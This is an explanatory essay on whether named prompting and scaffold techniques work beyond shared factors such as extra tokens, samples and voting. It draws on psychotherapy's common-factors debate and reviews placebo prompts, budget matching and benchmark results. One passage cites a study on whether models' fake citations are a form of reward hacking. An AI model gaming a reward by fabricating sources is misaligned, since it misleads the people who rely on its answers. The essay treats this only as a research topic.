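# Do Named Prompting and Agent-Scaffold Techniques Work Beyond Their Common Factors?

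## Background: the psychotherapy dispute and its counterpart in AI

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and a prompt is the input that a person or another program gives it. Researchers have published dozens of named techniques for wording prompts or building programs around a model, and many report that their technique makes the model reason more accurately or behave more safely. Most of these techniques change several things at once. For example, if a technique has three copies of a model argue about a question, the copies also write more text than a single model would, give more answers, and answer again after seeing an earlier attempt. Any of these changes could raise the score even if the arguing itself didn't help. It is therefore unclear whether each new technique works for the reason its inventors give or through something that most such techniques have in common.

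Psychotherapy researchers have argued since the 1930s over whether their named treatments work beyond their common factors. They have not settled the question, but the dispute led them to develop good methods for studying it, such as fair comparison groups, trials that remove one component of a treatment, and corrections for investigators who favour one side. No published study appears to apply all of these methods to prompting, so the parallel between the two fields is an inference from two separate literatures.

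### The Dodo bird verdict

In *Some Implicit Common Factors in Diverse Methods of Psychotherapy*, the American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig (1936) observed that practitioners of psychoanalysis, treatment by persuasion and Christian Science could all point to cures, although their theories contradicted one another. Each camp took its cures as proof of its theory. Rosenzweig reasoned that if contradictory theories all lead to success, success cannot show which theory is true, and the therapies may work through factors they share. When psychoanalysis succeeds, for example, the patient may simply be retraining poor social habits in the analyst's company, which would support Pavlov's theories rather than Freud's. Rosenzweig's candidates for the shared factors included emotional release, the personality of a good therapist, and a consistent doctrine, true or not, around which patients could reorganise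 themselves.

Rosenzweig's paper opens with a line from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, in which the Dodo judges a race with no clear course and declares, "Everybody has won, and all must have prizes." The Dodo bird verdict, the claim that genuine psychotherapies all work about equally well, takes its name from that line. Rosenzweig assumed equal success only for the sake of argument and called the assumption "not well-founded", because some treatments probably suit some cases better than others.

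The line became a verdict in 1975, when Lester Luborsky and two co-authors reviewed the available comparisons of therapies and counted few that had found a statistically significant winner. Sanders (2026), in *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel*, a doctoral thesis on the dispute, points out that this method is flawed because a trial that finds no significant difference has not shown that there is none. Samples in clinical psychology were often so small that a typical study would miss a small real effect about four times in five.

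A bigger quarrel was running at the same time. In 1952 the psychologist Hans Eysenck had suggested that most patients get better whether or not they have psychotherapy. Smith and Glass (1977), in *Meta-Analysis of Psychotherapy Outcome Studies*, answered with a new statistical method, meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. To combine studies that used different questionnaires, they needed a common unit, and they built one by dividing the difference between the two groups by the spread of scores:

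effect size = (mean of treated group − mean of control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from the average. Cohen's d divides the difference between two groups' averages by a standard deviation that combines the spread of both groups. Smith and Glass used the standard deviation of the control group alone, so their measure is similar to d but not identical, though later writers usually quote it as d. It averaged 0.68 across 833 measured effects from 375 studies. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average treated client did better than 75% of untreated people.

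Smith and Glass's comparison of therapies with one another matters more here. Average effects ranged from about 0.25 for Gestalt therapy, based on little data, to 0.9 for systematic desensitization, a behavioural treatment for phobias and other anxieties. As a group, the behavioural therapies averaged 0.8 and the others 0.6. But researchers studying behavioural therapies measured outcomes sooner after treatment, at about two months instead of five, and relied slightly more on outcome measures that are easy to bias. When Smith and Glass looked only at the roughly 50 studies that had tested both kinds of therapy against the same untreated group, the gap fell from 0.2 to 0.07, with a standard error of 0.06.

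Later work made the comparisons stricter. Wampold (1997) used only head-to-head trials between "bona fide" treatments, which trained therapists delivered and which had a recognised psychological rationale. The sign of a difference between two therapies depends only on which is subtracted from which, so the analysis assigned signs at random. If the therapies were equally effective, the differences should vary around zero no more than expected by chance. Wampold concluded that such treatments are roughly equivalent. Luborsky, Rosenthal and colleagues (2002), in *The Dodo bird verdict is alive and well*, pooled 17 meta-analyses of active treatments and found an average absolute difference of d = 0.20. The difference shrank further when they corrected for researcher allegiance, an investigator's belief or stake in one of the treatments.

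Sanders repeated Wampold's test on trials published up to 2021 and, unlike Wampold, found that the results varied more than chance allows. The average absolute difference between two individual treatments was g = 0.27 (g is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples). Yet the differences did not follow the schools of therapy. Two versions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on a patient's thoughts and habits, differed by 0.24 on average, while CBT beat therapies from other schools by only 0.15. These two figures are not quite comparable, because the 0.24 averages absolute values and the 0.15 averages signed ones, which can cancel out. Even when Sanders used absolute values throughout, whether a comparison crossed schools made no significant difference. More seriously, 88% of the trials carried a high risk of bias.

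So the strict claim that no genuine treatment ever beats another is probably false. A looser version has held up better, which is that the school a treatment belongs to predicts little about how well it works. Small differences still matter. Sanders cites a standard conversion by which an advantage of d = 0.20 means one extra good outcome for about every nine patients who get the better treatment, which would amount to many patients in a national health service.

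Estimates of therapy's overall benefit have also shrunk. In *Was Eysenck right after all?*, Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues (2018) found an unadjusted effect of g = 0.70 for adult depression, almost the same as the 1977 figure. The effect fell to 0.31 after they dropped trials with waiting-list controls, kept only trials with a low risk of bias and adjusted for unpublished results. They found no significant difference between types of therapy in the unadjusted data.

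### The case for common factors

*A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy* (Herbener and Damholdt, 2025) defines the two rival explanations. Specific factors are active ingredients that come from procedures unique to one treatment, such as the CBT exercises that teach patients to challenge their own beliefs. Common factors are active ingredients that many treatments share, such as a good relationship with the therapist or the expectation of getting better.

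The alliance is the common factor with the largest body of evidence. The psychologist Edward Bordin's influential account divides it into three parts: agreement between therapist and client on goals, agreement on tasks, and the bond between them. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of r = .278 between the quality of the alliance and the outcome of treatment. That is equivalent to d = 0.58, or about 8% of the variation in outcomes. Only 2% of the studies found a negative correlation, and the correlation for therapy over the internet was almost the same (r = .275).

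That 0.58 and the 0.20 between treatments come from different kinds of evidence, so comparing them doesn't show that common factors matter more. Investigators can randomly assign patients to treatments but not to a good alliance, and a patient who is already improving may like the therapist more as a result. Herbener and Damholdt note that few experiments have tested these common factors, and few studies have tracked which change comes first. They also note that research on specific factors often finds no effect, but that methodological problems, such as the difficulty of ensuring enough statistical power, make those null results hard to interpret. They don't pick a side, which seems right.

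Another reply is that the choice between specific techniques and common factors is a false one, because a therapist cannot deliver "expectation of improvement" on its own. The patient needs a treatment to expect something from, with a rationale and things to do. Rosenzweig's argument already implied this, since a consistent doctrine can only help if the therapist has one. The contextual model, which Herbener and Damholdt regard as the most developed modern theory of common factors, includes specific procedures as one of its three routes to change, alongside the relationship and the patient's expectations. In that model, the procedures help by getting people to do healthy things, whether or not they fix the original cause of the disorder. *The first session is the one that counts*, a study of the alliance, describes common factors as perhaps necessary but "clearly insufficient alone".

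### Prompting techniques and scaffolds

*Do clients train therapists to become eclectic and use the common factors?*, a study of experienced therapists, counts more than 400 named models of psychotherapy. Prompting has fewer named techniques, but the number is growing. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 1,565 papers and catalogued 58 prompting techniques for text, plus 40 for images, audio and other media. That count is more than two years old and excludes techniques that involve training the model. The report sorts the 58 text techniques into six categories and notes that some would fit in more than one, as one would expect if the techniques share parts.

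They define a prompting technique as a blueprint for structuring one prompt or a sequence of prompts. A plain prompt might be "A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. How long is the journey?" The best-known techniques would treat it as follows.

- Chain-of-thought has the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Example: add "Let's work through this step by step."
- Self-consistency uses the fact that a model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The program samples several and keeps the most common. Example: run the train question 20 times and accept "2 hours 25 minutes" because 14 runs gave it.
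- In self-correction, the model reviews its own answer and revises it. Example: follow up with "Check your answer for mistakes and fix any you find."
- Multi-agent debate gives the question to several instances of a model, shows each one the others' answers, lets them revise, and usually ends with a vote. Example: three instances answer, two change their minds after seeing the third, and the program takes the majority.
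- ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", alternates written reasoning with the use of tools. Example: the model writes "I need the arrival time", searches a timetable, receives the result and then does the subtraction.
- A persona, or role, tells the model who to be. Example: "You are an experienced railway timetable planner."

A scaffold is the program around the model. It controls what the model sees, how often it is called, which tools it has and how its outputs are combined. A coding scaffold, for example, might show the model a bug report, run the tests on its proposed fix, return the error messages and stop after ten tries. Self-consistency, debate and ReAct all need at least a simple scaffold to run the samples, pass answers between debaters or operate the search tool.

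### What the techniques share

Researchers have not agreed on a list of common factors for language models. The candidates below follow from how the techniques work, but experiments must determine whether each one accounts for the gains.

| Candidate common factor | How it could raise a score by itself | Techniques that share it |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to reason at all | The model works through steps before it commits to an answer | Chain-of-thought; usually also self-consistency, self-correction, debate and ReAct |
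| More tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) | Each extra token allows more computation before the final answer | All of the above; personas only if they lengthen the answer |
| More samples | A vote cancels some random errors | Self-consistency and debate |
| Further attempts | A later answer can repair an earlier one | Self-correction, debate, ReAct and scaffolds that retry after a failure |
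| A clear output format | The scoring program finds the answer more often | ReAct, self-consistency and debate, whose programs must extract something from the text; many chain-of-thought prompts |
| Prompt tuning (repeated rewording by hand or by program) | Polished wording beats a first draft | All of them, including personas |

Majority voting, one of these factors, can raise accuracy on its own. If a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time and its errors are independent from one sample to the next, the majority of three samples is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. A majority vote in a three-instance debate would therefore be about 5 percentage points (pp) more accurate than a single answer, even before any instance has seen another's argument. Real samples often share the same mistake, so the gain is usually smaller. If the model is right only 40%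 of the time, the vote lowers accuracy to about 35%.

The same feature can be a specific ingredient in one technique and a common factor in another. Self-consistency is meant to work by drawing extra samples, so a gain from them supports its theory. Debate is meant to work through the exchange of arguments, which makes the extra samples it produces a rival explanation for any gain. An experimenter therefore has to know how a technique's inventors say it works before deciding what to hold constant. The claim for chain-of-thought might be that useful intermediate steps help, or only that writing more before answering helps, and those claims need different controls.

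Output format can raise or lower scores. Schulhoff and colleagues cite one study in which demanding structured output made models perform worse on some tasks, and a rebuttal that attributes that result to flaws in the study and suggests structure may help. Prompt tuning is easier to overlook because papers often print only the final prompt. Schulhoff and colleagues describe prompt engineering as repeatedly running a prompt on a dataset, evaluating the results, and changing the prompt. If inventors do this thirty times for their own technique and once for the baseline, some of the gain comes from the extra tuning.

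Personas share the fewest of these factors. Adding a sentence about a railway planner to the prompt provides no extra samples or second attempt, and it needn't make the answer longer. This makes the effect of a persona fairly easy to isolate. Once the experimenter has tuned both prompts equally and checked the length of the answers, few other explanations for a gain remain.

### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

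Psychotherapy trials and prompting papers both test packages of components. A trial of CBT tests a manual, a number of sessions, a set of therapists and a way of measuring improvement, all at once. A paper on multi-agent debate tests particular prompts, a number of instances and rounds, a voting rule and a scoring script. Sanders separates individual treatments from the families they belong to, and prompting research needs the same separation. Debate is a family, and a debate with three instances, two rounds and a given set of prompts is one package within it. If prompting resembles psychotherapy on this point, two debate packages could differ from each other as much as either differs from self-consistency. This is a guess from the therapy data, but it would be easy to check.

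In both fields, the people who invent a named technique are often the first to test it. Smith and Glass suspected that researchers tend to evaluate the therapy they like best and to choose clients, circumstances and measures that favor it. Someone who proposes a prompting technique likewise chooses the benchmark, model and baseline.

Testing prompts differs greatly from testing therapies, and most of the differences favour the AI researcher. Nobody can return a patient to the state they were in before treatment and try something else, so therapy trials compare different groups of people and need many of them to average out the differences. A model with fixed weights can start afresh on the same question under every condition, which makes each question its own control. AI trials are also cheaper and faster. A researcher can test a prompt without one of its parts by deleting a line and running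 the benchmark again, while the same test of a therapy requires recruiting patients and waiting months.

The therapeutic alliance, the best-documented common factor in psychotherapy, also has no obvious counterpart when a program sends a question to a model. Cuijpers and colleagues warn that patients know whether they are getting the treatment, and that being on a waiting list may discourage them from acting on their problems, which makes the therapy look better than it is. A baseline run has no waiting period that could produce this effect. However, the people who tune the prompts and grade the answers usually know which condition is which, so they could still bias the comparison.

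Findings about AI techniques can go out of date faster than findings about psychotherapy. Flückiger and colleagues could pool studies from 1978 to 2017 because people in therapy had not changed much in that time. Developers replace language models within months, and a new model may already do what a technique was meant to add, so a sound result from 2023 may not apply to a system on sale now. For example, developers train reasoning models to reason at length before answering, without being told to, so adding "work step by step" to the prompt may help little.

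The Dodo bird verdict may also not carry over to AI for this reason. Prompting techniques need not be equally good, and a scaffold that gives a model a working search engine has an ingredient that extra text cannot replace. The methods don't depend on the verdict, however. Comparing a package with the same package minus one part gives a usable answer whether or not that part matters, and researchers can repeat the comparison each time the model changes.

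## Choosing what to compare the technique with

A claim such as "this prompt makes models better at coding" is too vague to test. An experimenter should first write down the exact package, the models it should work on, the outcome it should improve and the mechanism that should produce the improvement. In a fair test of the mechanism, the comparison condition includes everything in the package except that mechanism.

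*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) did this for a coding prompt based on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their theories rather than confirm them. The package was a long set of instructions telling the model to treat its program as a hypothesis, design severe tests for it and revise it before answering. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, a strong commercial model, and Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a tiny one that runs on a laptop. The outcome was the share of 164 short Python problems on which the model's program passed a large set of automatic tests. The proposed mechanism was Popper's procedure itself, rather than the benefit of having any headings and steps to follow. Before collecting the data, İşcan also publicly recorded thresholds, such as a gain of at least 5 percentage points over a bare request.

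Details like these can decide the result. The Popper prompt beat the bare request by 14 percentage points in a pilot on seven problems, but by only 0.6 points on 163 problems. The prompt was about 4,900 tokens long, and one way of running the small model cut inputs off at 2,048 tokens without warning. An experimenter who missed that would have compared the bare request with nearly the same input.

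### Four kinds of comparison

The table shows the main options, using a debate between three copies of a model as the example.

| Comparison | What it would be for debate | What a win shows | What a win leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | One copy answers the bare question | The package helps | Which part helps, since extra samples or tokens could be enough |
| Placebo control | Three copies exchange text of the same length with no arguments about the question, then revise and vote | The arguments help | Whether the placebo text distracted the copies |
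| Common-factors control | The model answers independently as many times as in the debate, and the program takes a vote | The package does more than extra samples | Which other part of the debate helps |
| Rival technique given equal care | Self-correction, with prompts that the experimenter tuned for just as long | The package is the better choice for this task | Why it is better |

The right comparison depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to use debate at all can start by comparing it with asking the bare question, while someone choosing between debate and self-correction needs to compare those two. Only the placebo and common-factors controls test the inventors' explanation of why a technique works. A placebo imitates the technique's form, while a common-factors control supplies the shared ingredient without that form.

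*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compared a bare question with the same question plus a request for at least two academic citations. Because a longer answer has more room for citations, a third version asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources. Comparing the two requests isolates the effect of asking for citations, while comparing either one with the bare question also includes the effect of giving the model any instruction at all.

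### What psychotherapy's control groups show

Psychotherapy research shows how much the choice of control can change a result. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024) pooled 333 trials with 41,480 participants in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*. Therapy beat waiting lists by g = 0.95 but usual care by only 0.63, and the gap remained after they adjusted for other differences between the trials. Patients in therapy improved by similar amounts in both kinds of trial, but patients on waiting lists improved by 0.37, compared with 0.64 for those in usual care. Waiting lists therefore seem to inflate the result by holding back the control group's improvement. An earlier review by Mohr and colleagues, summarised in *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants*, even found larger effects against waiting lists than against no treatment.

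A baseline prompt can also limit a model's performance, for instance by telling it to answer without showing any working. Readers may miss this if the prompt is only called a "baseline". The word "control" causes the same problem in psychotherapy research. *Exploring the Moderating Effect of Control Group Type on Intervention Effectiveness* (Caldwell, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) notes that only 11 of 20 reviews of school mental health programmes described which kind of control each study had used.

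Controls can also receive less treatment overall. In *Comparing apples and oranges in youth depression treatments?*, Stringaris, Burman and colleagues (2025) found that in trials of psychotherapy for depressed children and teenagers, the treated groups received an average of 13.8 hours of care and the control groups 5.2. When trials with waiting-list controls were excluded, the gap was still substantial but no longer statistically significant. They call such controls "easy-to-beat comparators". A technique that makes ten calls to a model has the same advantage over a baseline that makes one.

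Stricter controls shrink the measured benefit. *Efficacy of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety-Related Disorders* (Bhattacharya, Goicoechea and colleagues, 2022) pooled ten recent trials comparing CBT with a psychological placebo and found an advantage of only g = 0.24. Two earlier reviews of placebo-controlled trials had found 0.73 and 0.56, but seven of the ten newer trials treated post-traumatic stress disorder, so the drop may partly be due to the disorder treated.

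A control can also be too strong. Four of the ten trials used present-centred therapy as the control, in which therapists help patients handle current stresses without using CBT techniques. CBT beat it by just 0.11, but beat the other placebos by 0.36. There is growing evidence that present-centred therapy is itself an effective treatment. If it is, we can learn little from the small difference about whether CBT works.

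A good psychotherapy placebo would include a warm therapist, a believable rationale and the same number and length of sessions, and would leave out only the treatment's characteristic techniques. Locher, Gaab and Blease (2018), in *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo*, argue that trials rarely manage this. They add that it seems impossible to keep patients and therapists from knowing which treatment they are in, because therapy is a conversation.

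A placebo therapist's rationale and warmth both seem to matter. In *Effects and Components of Placebos with a Psychological Treatment Rationale* (2019), Gaab, Kossowsky and colleagues showed 421 healthy volunteers videos of moving green shapes in three experiments, using the same video for everyone within each experiment. The video improved mood or reduced stress when a friendly experimenter gave a made-up psychological explanation of why it would help. When a neutral experimenter gave the explanation, the video mostly had no effect, although it made people calmer in one experiment. Friendliness without the explanation, which one experiment tested, also had no effect. So a placebo therapist who is bored or offers no rationale is a weaker control than the trial's description suggests.

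One way around the problem is to compare a treatment with its opposite. Locher and colleagues describe a trial in which some patients with panic disorder learned to raise the carbon dioxide level in their breath and others learned to lower it. Neither group did better than the other, which suggests that the theory about breathing did not explain the benefit. The same design would take very little effort to use with prompts. İşcan wrote an opposite of the Popper prompt to make the model look for confirmation, but didn't run it on the coding problems.

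### Placebo prompts

Placebos are much easier to build for prompts. The experimenter can copy a prompt's length, layout and tone and replace the content that is supposed to do the work. İşcan compared the full Popper prompt with three controls:

| Prompt | Small model: at least one of eight programs passed | Claude Sonnet 4.6: its single program passed |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 34.8% | 95.1% |
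| Popper's terms as headings, with nothing under them | 56.7% | 95.7% |
| Placebo: general coding advice of the same length | 54.3% | 96.9% |
| Full Popper prompt | 56.7% | 95.7% |

The full Popper prompt raised the small model's score by 22 pp over the bare request, but empty headings did just as well, and generic advice came within 2.4 pp. The gain seems to come from having some structure in the prompt, though a comparison with the bare request alone would have made it look like strong evidence for Popper's method. The Popperian content may still add a modest benefit, since the 95% confidence interval for the full prompt's lead over the placebo runs from −4.3 to +9.2 pp. The strong model adds little evidence, because at 95% it had almost no room to improve. The small model's figures also count a problem as solved if any of eight programs passed, and a user without tests couldn't tell which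 one had.

İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, turned this approach into a two-step rule: a technique must first beat a baseline that lacks its special content, then beat a placebo with the same form. If it passes only the first step, İşcan attributes the gain to its form. The study applied the rule to self-repair, in which a model sees what went wrong with its program and tries again. Small models had four attempts at each of 40 hard tasks. They wrote a program that passed the visible tests on 10 tasks when given real information about their errors, and on 12 when given prompts of the same form but no useful error content. Forty tasks are too few to show that the two kinds of prompt work equally well, and İşcan doesn't claim that they do. But the result doesn't support the idea that these models learn from the error report.

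Specific content sometimes beats a placebo. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a method that makes a model fill in separate slots for facts, heuristics and emotions. Three sham versions used the same kind of structure with other slot names, which in one sham were meaningless symbols. On the main measure of consistency, the real version clearly beat two of the shams (g = 1.23 to 1.36). Its lead over the sham with meaningless names was also large (g = 0.97) but not statistically significant. However, one of the two shams it clearly beat was not inert, since it raised a different measure to about five times its value without any structure. Experimenters should therefore run the bare prompt alongside any placebo, to check whether the technique won because the placebo did harm.

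The simplest placebo is random text. Adding worked examples to a prompt also makes it longer. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) argues that studies of how such examples change a model's internal state should always include a control with random text of the same length. This control requires one extra pass through the model per example, so there is little reason to leave it out.

### ReasonLab: eight techniques under one protocol

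Most papers test one technique with their own models, wording and scoring, which makes it hard to compare techniques across papers. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) used the same procedure to test eight techniques, including a direct prompt that asked only for the letter of the right answer. The tests used ten sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, physics, mathematics and industrial sensors. The 480,927 evaluations covered about 4,300 different questions and 27 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting.

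Only 12 of the 27 configurations ran all eight techniques, so the comparison between techniques uses only those 12. Eight were models with no built-in reasoning switched on, and four were reasoning models with publicly available weights. Within each group, every technique was tested on the same questions with the same models, and one program extracted all the answers. The table gives each technique's average change in accuracy from the direct prompt, whose accuracy was 48.27% in the first group and 70.84% in the second.

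| Technique | What it asks for | Without built-in reasoning | With reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Analogical | Invent three similar problems, solve them, then answer | +4.69 pp | −0.37 pp |
| Plan-and-Solve | Gather information, make a plan, then answer step by step | +4.61 pp | −0.51 pp |
| Chain-of-thought | Think step by step | +4.41 pp | −0.14 pp |
| CoT-Expert | Think step by step as a reliability engineer | +4.25 pp | −0.50 pp |
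| CoT-Inductive | Use step-by-step inductive reasoning | +3.92 pp | −0.17 pp |
| Self-Generate | Write a background document, then answer from it | −1.09 pp | −2.95 pp |
| Prompt-Repeat | Answer directly after reading the prompt several times | −1.15 pp | −0.39 pp |

The top five are reasoning triggers, which tell the model to reason before it answers. Without built-in reasoning, each of them beat the direct prompt (p < 10⁻⁶), but they didn't differ significantly from one another, and only 0.77 percentage points separated the best from the worst. Having the model invent and solve three practice problems worked about as well as a trigger of one short sentence. Adding a persona to that sentence didn't help either.

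With reasoning enabled, the benefit disappeared. No trigger except Self-Generate changed accuracy by more than 0.51 pp, and none of those changes was significant. Self-Generate clearly lowered accuracy, by 2.95 pp. Preet and colleagues suggest that this is because it replaces the material the model answers from with a new background document, which can be wrong.

This looks a lot like a Dodo bird result, since five techniques with different rationales all beat no treatment by about the same amount. Preet and colleagues think the shared factor is that the model works through the problem instead of answering immediately. That would also explain why the triggers do nothing for models that already reason. As in psychotherapy, the rough equality holds only among plausible treatments. Prompt-Repeat and Self-Generate, which don't ask the model to reason, didn't help.

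Prompt-Repeat also serves as a rough placebo. It makes the prompt much longer without asking for reasoning, so its failure is evidence that a longer prompt alone isn't enough. But it doesn't make the model's answer longer, so ReasonLab can't separate the benefit of useful intermediate steps from that of extra output tokens. The five triggers may also not be equally effective. Preet and colleagues don't report an equivalence test, which would check whether the differences are smaller than a margin fixed in advance, and the best trigger varied by dataset.

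The direct prompt may also have exaggerated the triggers' benefit. It told models to give only a letter, which discourages them from working through the problem, as many current models do without being told to. Like a waiting list, this instruction may hold the control group back, so some of the 4 pp gain could come from removing it. A third condition, with the bare question and no limit on how the model answers, would test this.

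Preet and colleagues also measured the effect of switching on a model's built-in reasoning. With the direct prompt, this raised GPT-5.4's score by 12.74 pp, from 61.20% to 73.94%, but Claude Sonnet 4's by only 2.10 pp. They excluded an even larger gain for GPT-5 because that model sometimes reasoned with the setting off. Allowing eight times as many reasoning tokens added only another 0.48 to 2.10 pp, probably because the models used no more than a fifth of the larger allowance.

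From these figures they conclude that the choice of prompt matters much less than enabling reasoning. That holds for GPT-5.4, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because they didn't test the triggers on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning off. The gains from triggers and from built-in reasoning therefore come from different models. Claude's 2.10 pp gain from built-in reasoning is also smaller than the average gain from any of the five triggers. A better test would run the same model with a trigger, with built-in reasoning, with both and with neither.

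The study also covers only multiple-choice questions, so it provides little evidence about essays, software projects or agents that use tools. Each configuration answered each question once, so the study could not test self-consistency, debate or other methods that need several samples. Preet and colleagues used published templates without tuning them, which treats the techniques alike but can still disadvantage some. For example, the Self-Analogical template included an instruction to vary the "failure modes" and "sensor" in the model's practice problems, even when the question was about medicine. Self-Analogical's first place also depends on how the scoring program extracts the final answer.

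### The falling value of "think step by step"

The benefit of reasoning triggers has changed as models have changed. Early work on chain-of-thought in 2022 found that worked examples with intermediate steps, or just the phrase "Let's think step by step", improved reasoning in models that otherwise tended to answer straight away. By 2024, a meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues, which Preet and colleagues describe, had found that the technique helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. Those results are now mostly of historical interest because many newer models write out their steps anyway.

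Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, measured the change on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Unlike ReasonLab, they did not restrict how the models answered the bare question. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, from 67.3% to 81.4%. It added only 2.3 pp each for Mathstral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, which had more training in mathematical reasoning. All three are small models from 2024, and the study used a single dataset, so the results are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size today.

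Results in other areas are mixed. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) compared direct and chain-of-thought prompts on clinical reasoning tasks with six models. Chain-of-thought prompts raised scores by 3 pp on average, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 gained nothing. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, lost 0.5 pp, while DeepSeek R1, also a reasoning model, gained 5 pp. With only 40 test items, none of these differences means much by itself.

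The older form of chain-of-thought, with worked examples in the prompt, can now lower accuracy. Mathstral scored 83.8% on the bare question but at most 74.2% when Pushkin and colleagues added examples from the dataset. They suggest that the model has to imitate the style and format of the examples, which distracts it from the problem. Developers still often use such prompts as the baseline when they release a model. A new technique that scored 80% with Mathstral would beat that baseline by almost 6 percentage points but still do worse than the bare question.

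## Matching the computing budget

When a technique calls the model many times, a fair comparison needs more than a good baseline prompt. Debate, self-correction and most agent scaffolds use several times more computation per question than a single answer does. This extra computation is common to all multi-call techniques and can raise scores by more than 10 percentage points, so it is the most important common factor to rule out. Researchers usually do this with a budget-matched control, which gives self-consistency the same number of calls or tokens as the technique.

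### What a vote achieves by itself

Suppose a question has two options and a model answers it n times, where n is odd. If each answer is independent and right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways exactly k of the n answers can be right. For nine answers and p = 0.6, the sum is 0.251 + 0.251 + 0.161 + 0.060 + 0.010 = 0.733. So voting over nine answers raises accuracy from 60% to 73.3%, compared with 64.8% for three answers. A debate that makes nine calls must therefore beat 73.3%. If it scored 70%, it would be 10 points better than a single answer but about 3 points worse than a vote.

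Voting can also make a control too weak. If single answers are correct 40% of the time, a vote over nine of them is correct only 26.7% of the time, so a debate that stayed at 40% would beat the vote without improving on a single answer. Experimenters should therefore report single-answer accuracy as well.

With more than two options, voting helps whenever the right answer is more common than any one wrong answer. For a model that is right 40% of the time, voting raises accuracy if the errors are spread evenly over four wrong options, at 15% each, but lowers it if 45% of the answers are the same wrong option.

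Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, use a standard formula to show how far shared mistakes reduce the gain from voting:

effective number of votes = n ÷ (1 + ρ(n − 1))

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two answers. If ρ is 0.3, nine answers are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and adding more answers can never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 3.3. Under this approximation, the vote in the 60% example would reach about 63% instead of 73%. Since ρ differs between models and tasks, the experimenter has to measure the vote's accuracy by running it rather than calculate it.

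Debate can make the errors of a model's copies more correlated. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate difficult multiple-choice questions. The copies ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. This is a concern for anyone who treats agreement between copies as a sign that an answer is safe.

### What to hold equal

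"The same budget" can mean several things. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) distinguishes the number of calls, the total number of tokens and the money spent, with tokens read and tokens written charged at separate rates. Budgets can also be matched on waiting time.

The table compares a nine-sample vote with a three-round debate among three copies of a model. The question is 100 tokens long and each answer is 300. In the second and third rounds, each copy rereads the question and reads the other two copies' latest answers. The last column applies the vote formula to the 60% model, assuming independent answers and an odd number of votes.

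| What is held equal | Nine-sample vote | Debate | Samples the debate's budget would buy | Score the debate must beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 9 | 9 | 9 | 73.3% |
| Tokens written | 2,700 | 2,700 | 9 | 73.3% |
| Money, if writing a token costs five times as much as reading one | 14,400 units | 18,000 units | 11 | 75.3% |
| Tokens read and written | 3,600 | 7,200 | 18 | 80.1% (17 votes) |
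| Waiting time, if calls run side by side | 1 answer | 3 answers in a row | As many as the hardware can run | Depends on the hardware |

A debate that scored 77% would win if the experimenter matched calls and lose if they matched total tokens. The right measure depends on the decision. A company that pays for every token should match spending, while someone waiting for an answer should match time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi has a useful rule for testing whether the exchange of arguments helps. The control must use at least as much of the chosen resource as the debate to show that debate adds something, but a control that uses no more than the debate is enough to show that it adds nothing. A tie between a nine-sample vote and the debate in the table would therefore be strong evidence against the debate, which processed far more text. If the vote loses, the extra text could explain the debate's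 advantage.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the computing budget in a way that puts debate at a disadvantage. They gave each copy a fixed window of tokens for both reading and writing, so every message from another copy left fewer tokens for its own reasoning. Across 980 settings, using five small models and four sets of questions, voting matched or beat debate in 93%. Voting was significantly better in 57% of the settings, and debate was significantly better in 0.5%. With a window of 1,200 tokens, voting led by 42 points, or by 13.7 after excluding settings where the debaters had almost no room left to write. With 6,000 tokens, the lead was under 1 point. Their theory predicts no such penalty for debate if reading doesn't count against the window, and they cite a study by Wunderlich and colleagues that gave each copy its own window and found that debate did better.

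Methods with the same token limit can use very different amounts of it. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) allowed every method up to 960 tokens per question. In four comparisons, covering two models on two datasets, voting won twice, debate once and a single answer once. Debate won by 43.7% to 40.3% on questions that require combining several facts. On that dataset, debates typically used between 422 and 518 tokens and votes between 26 and 117, so debate may have won because it used more tokens.

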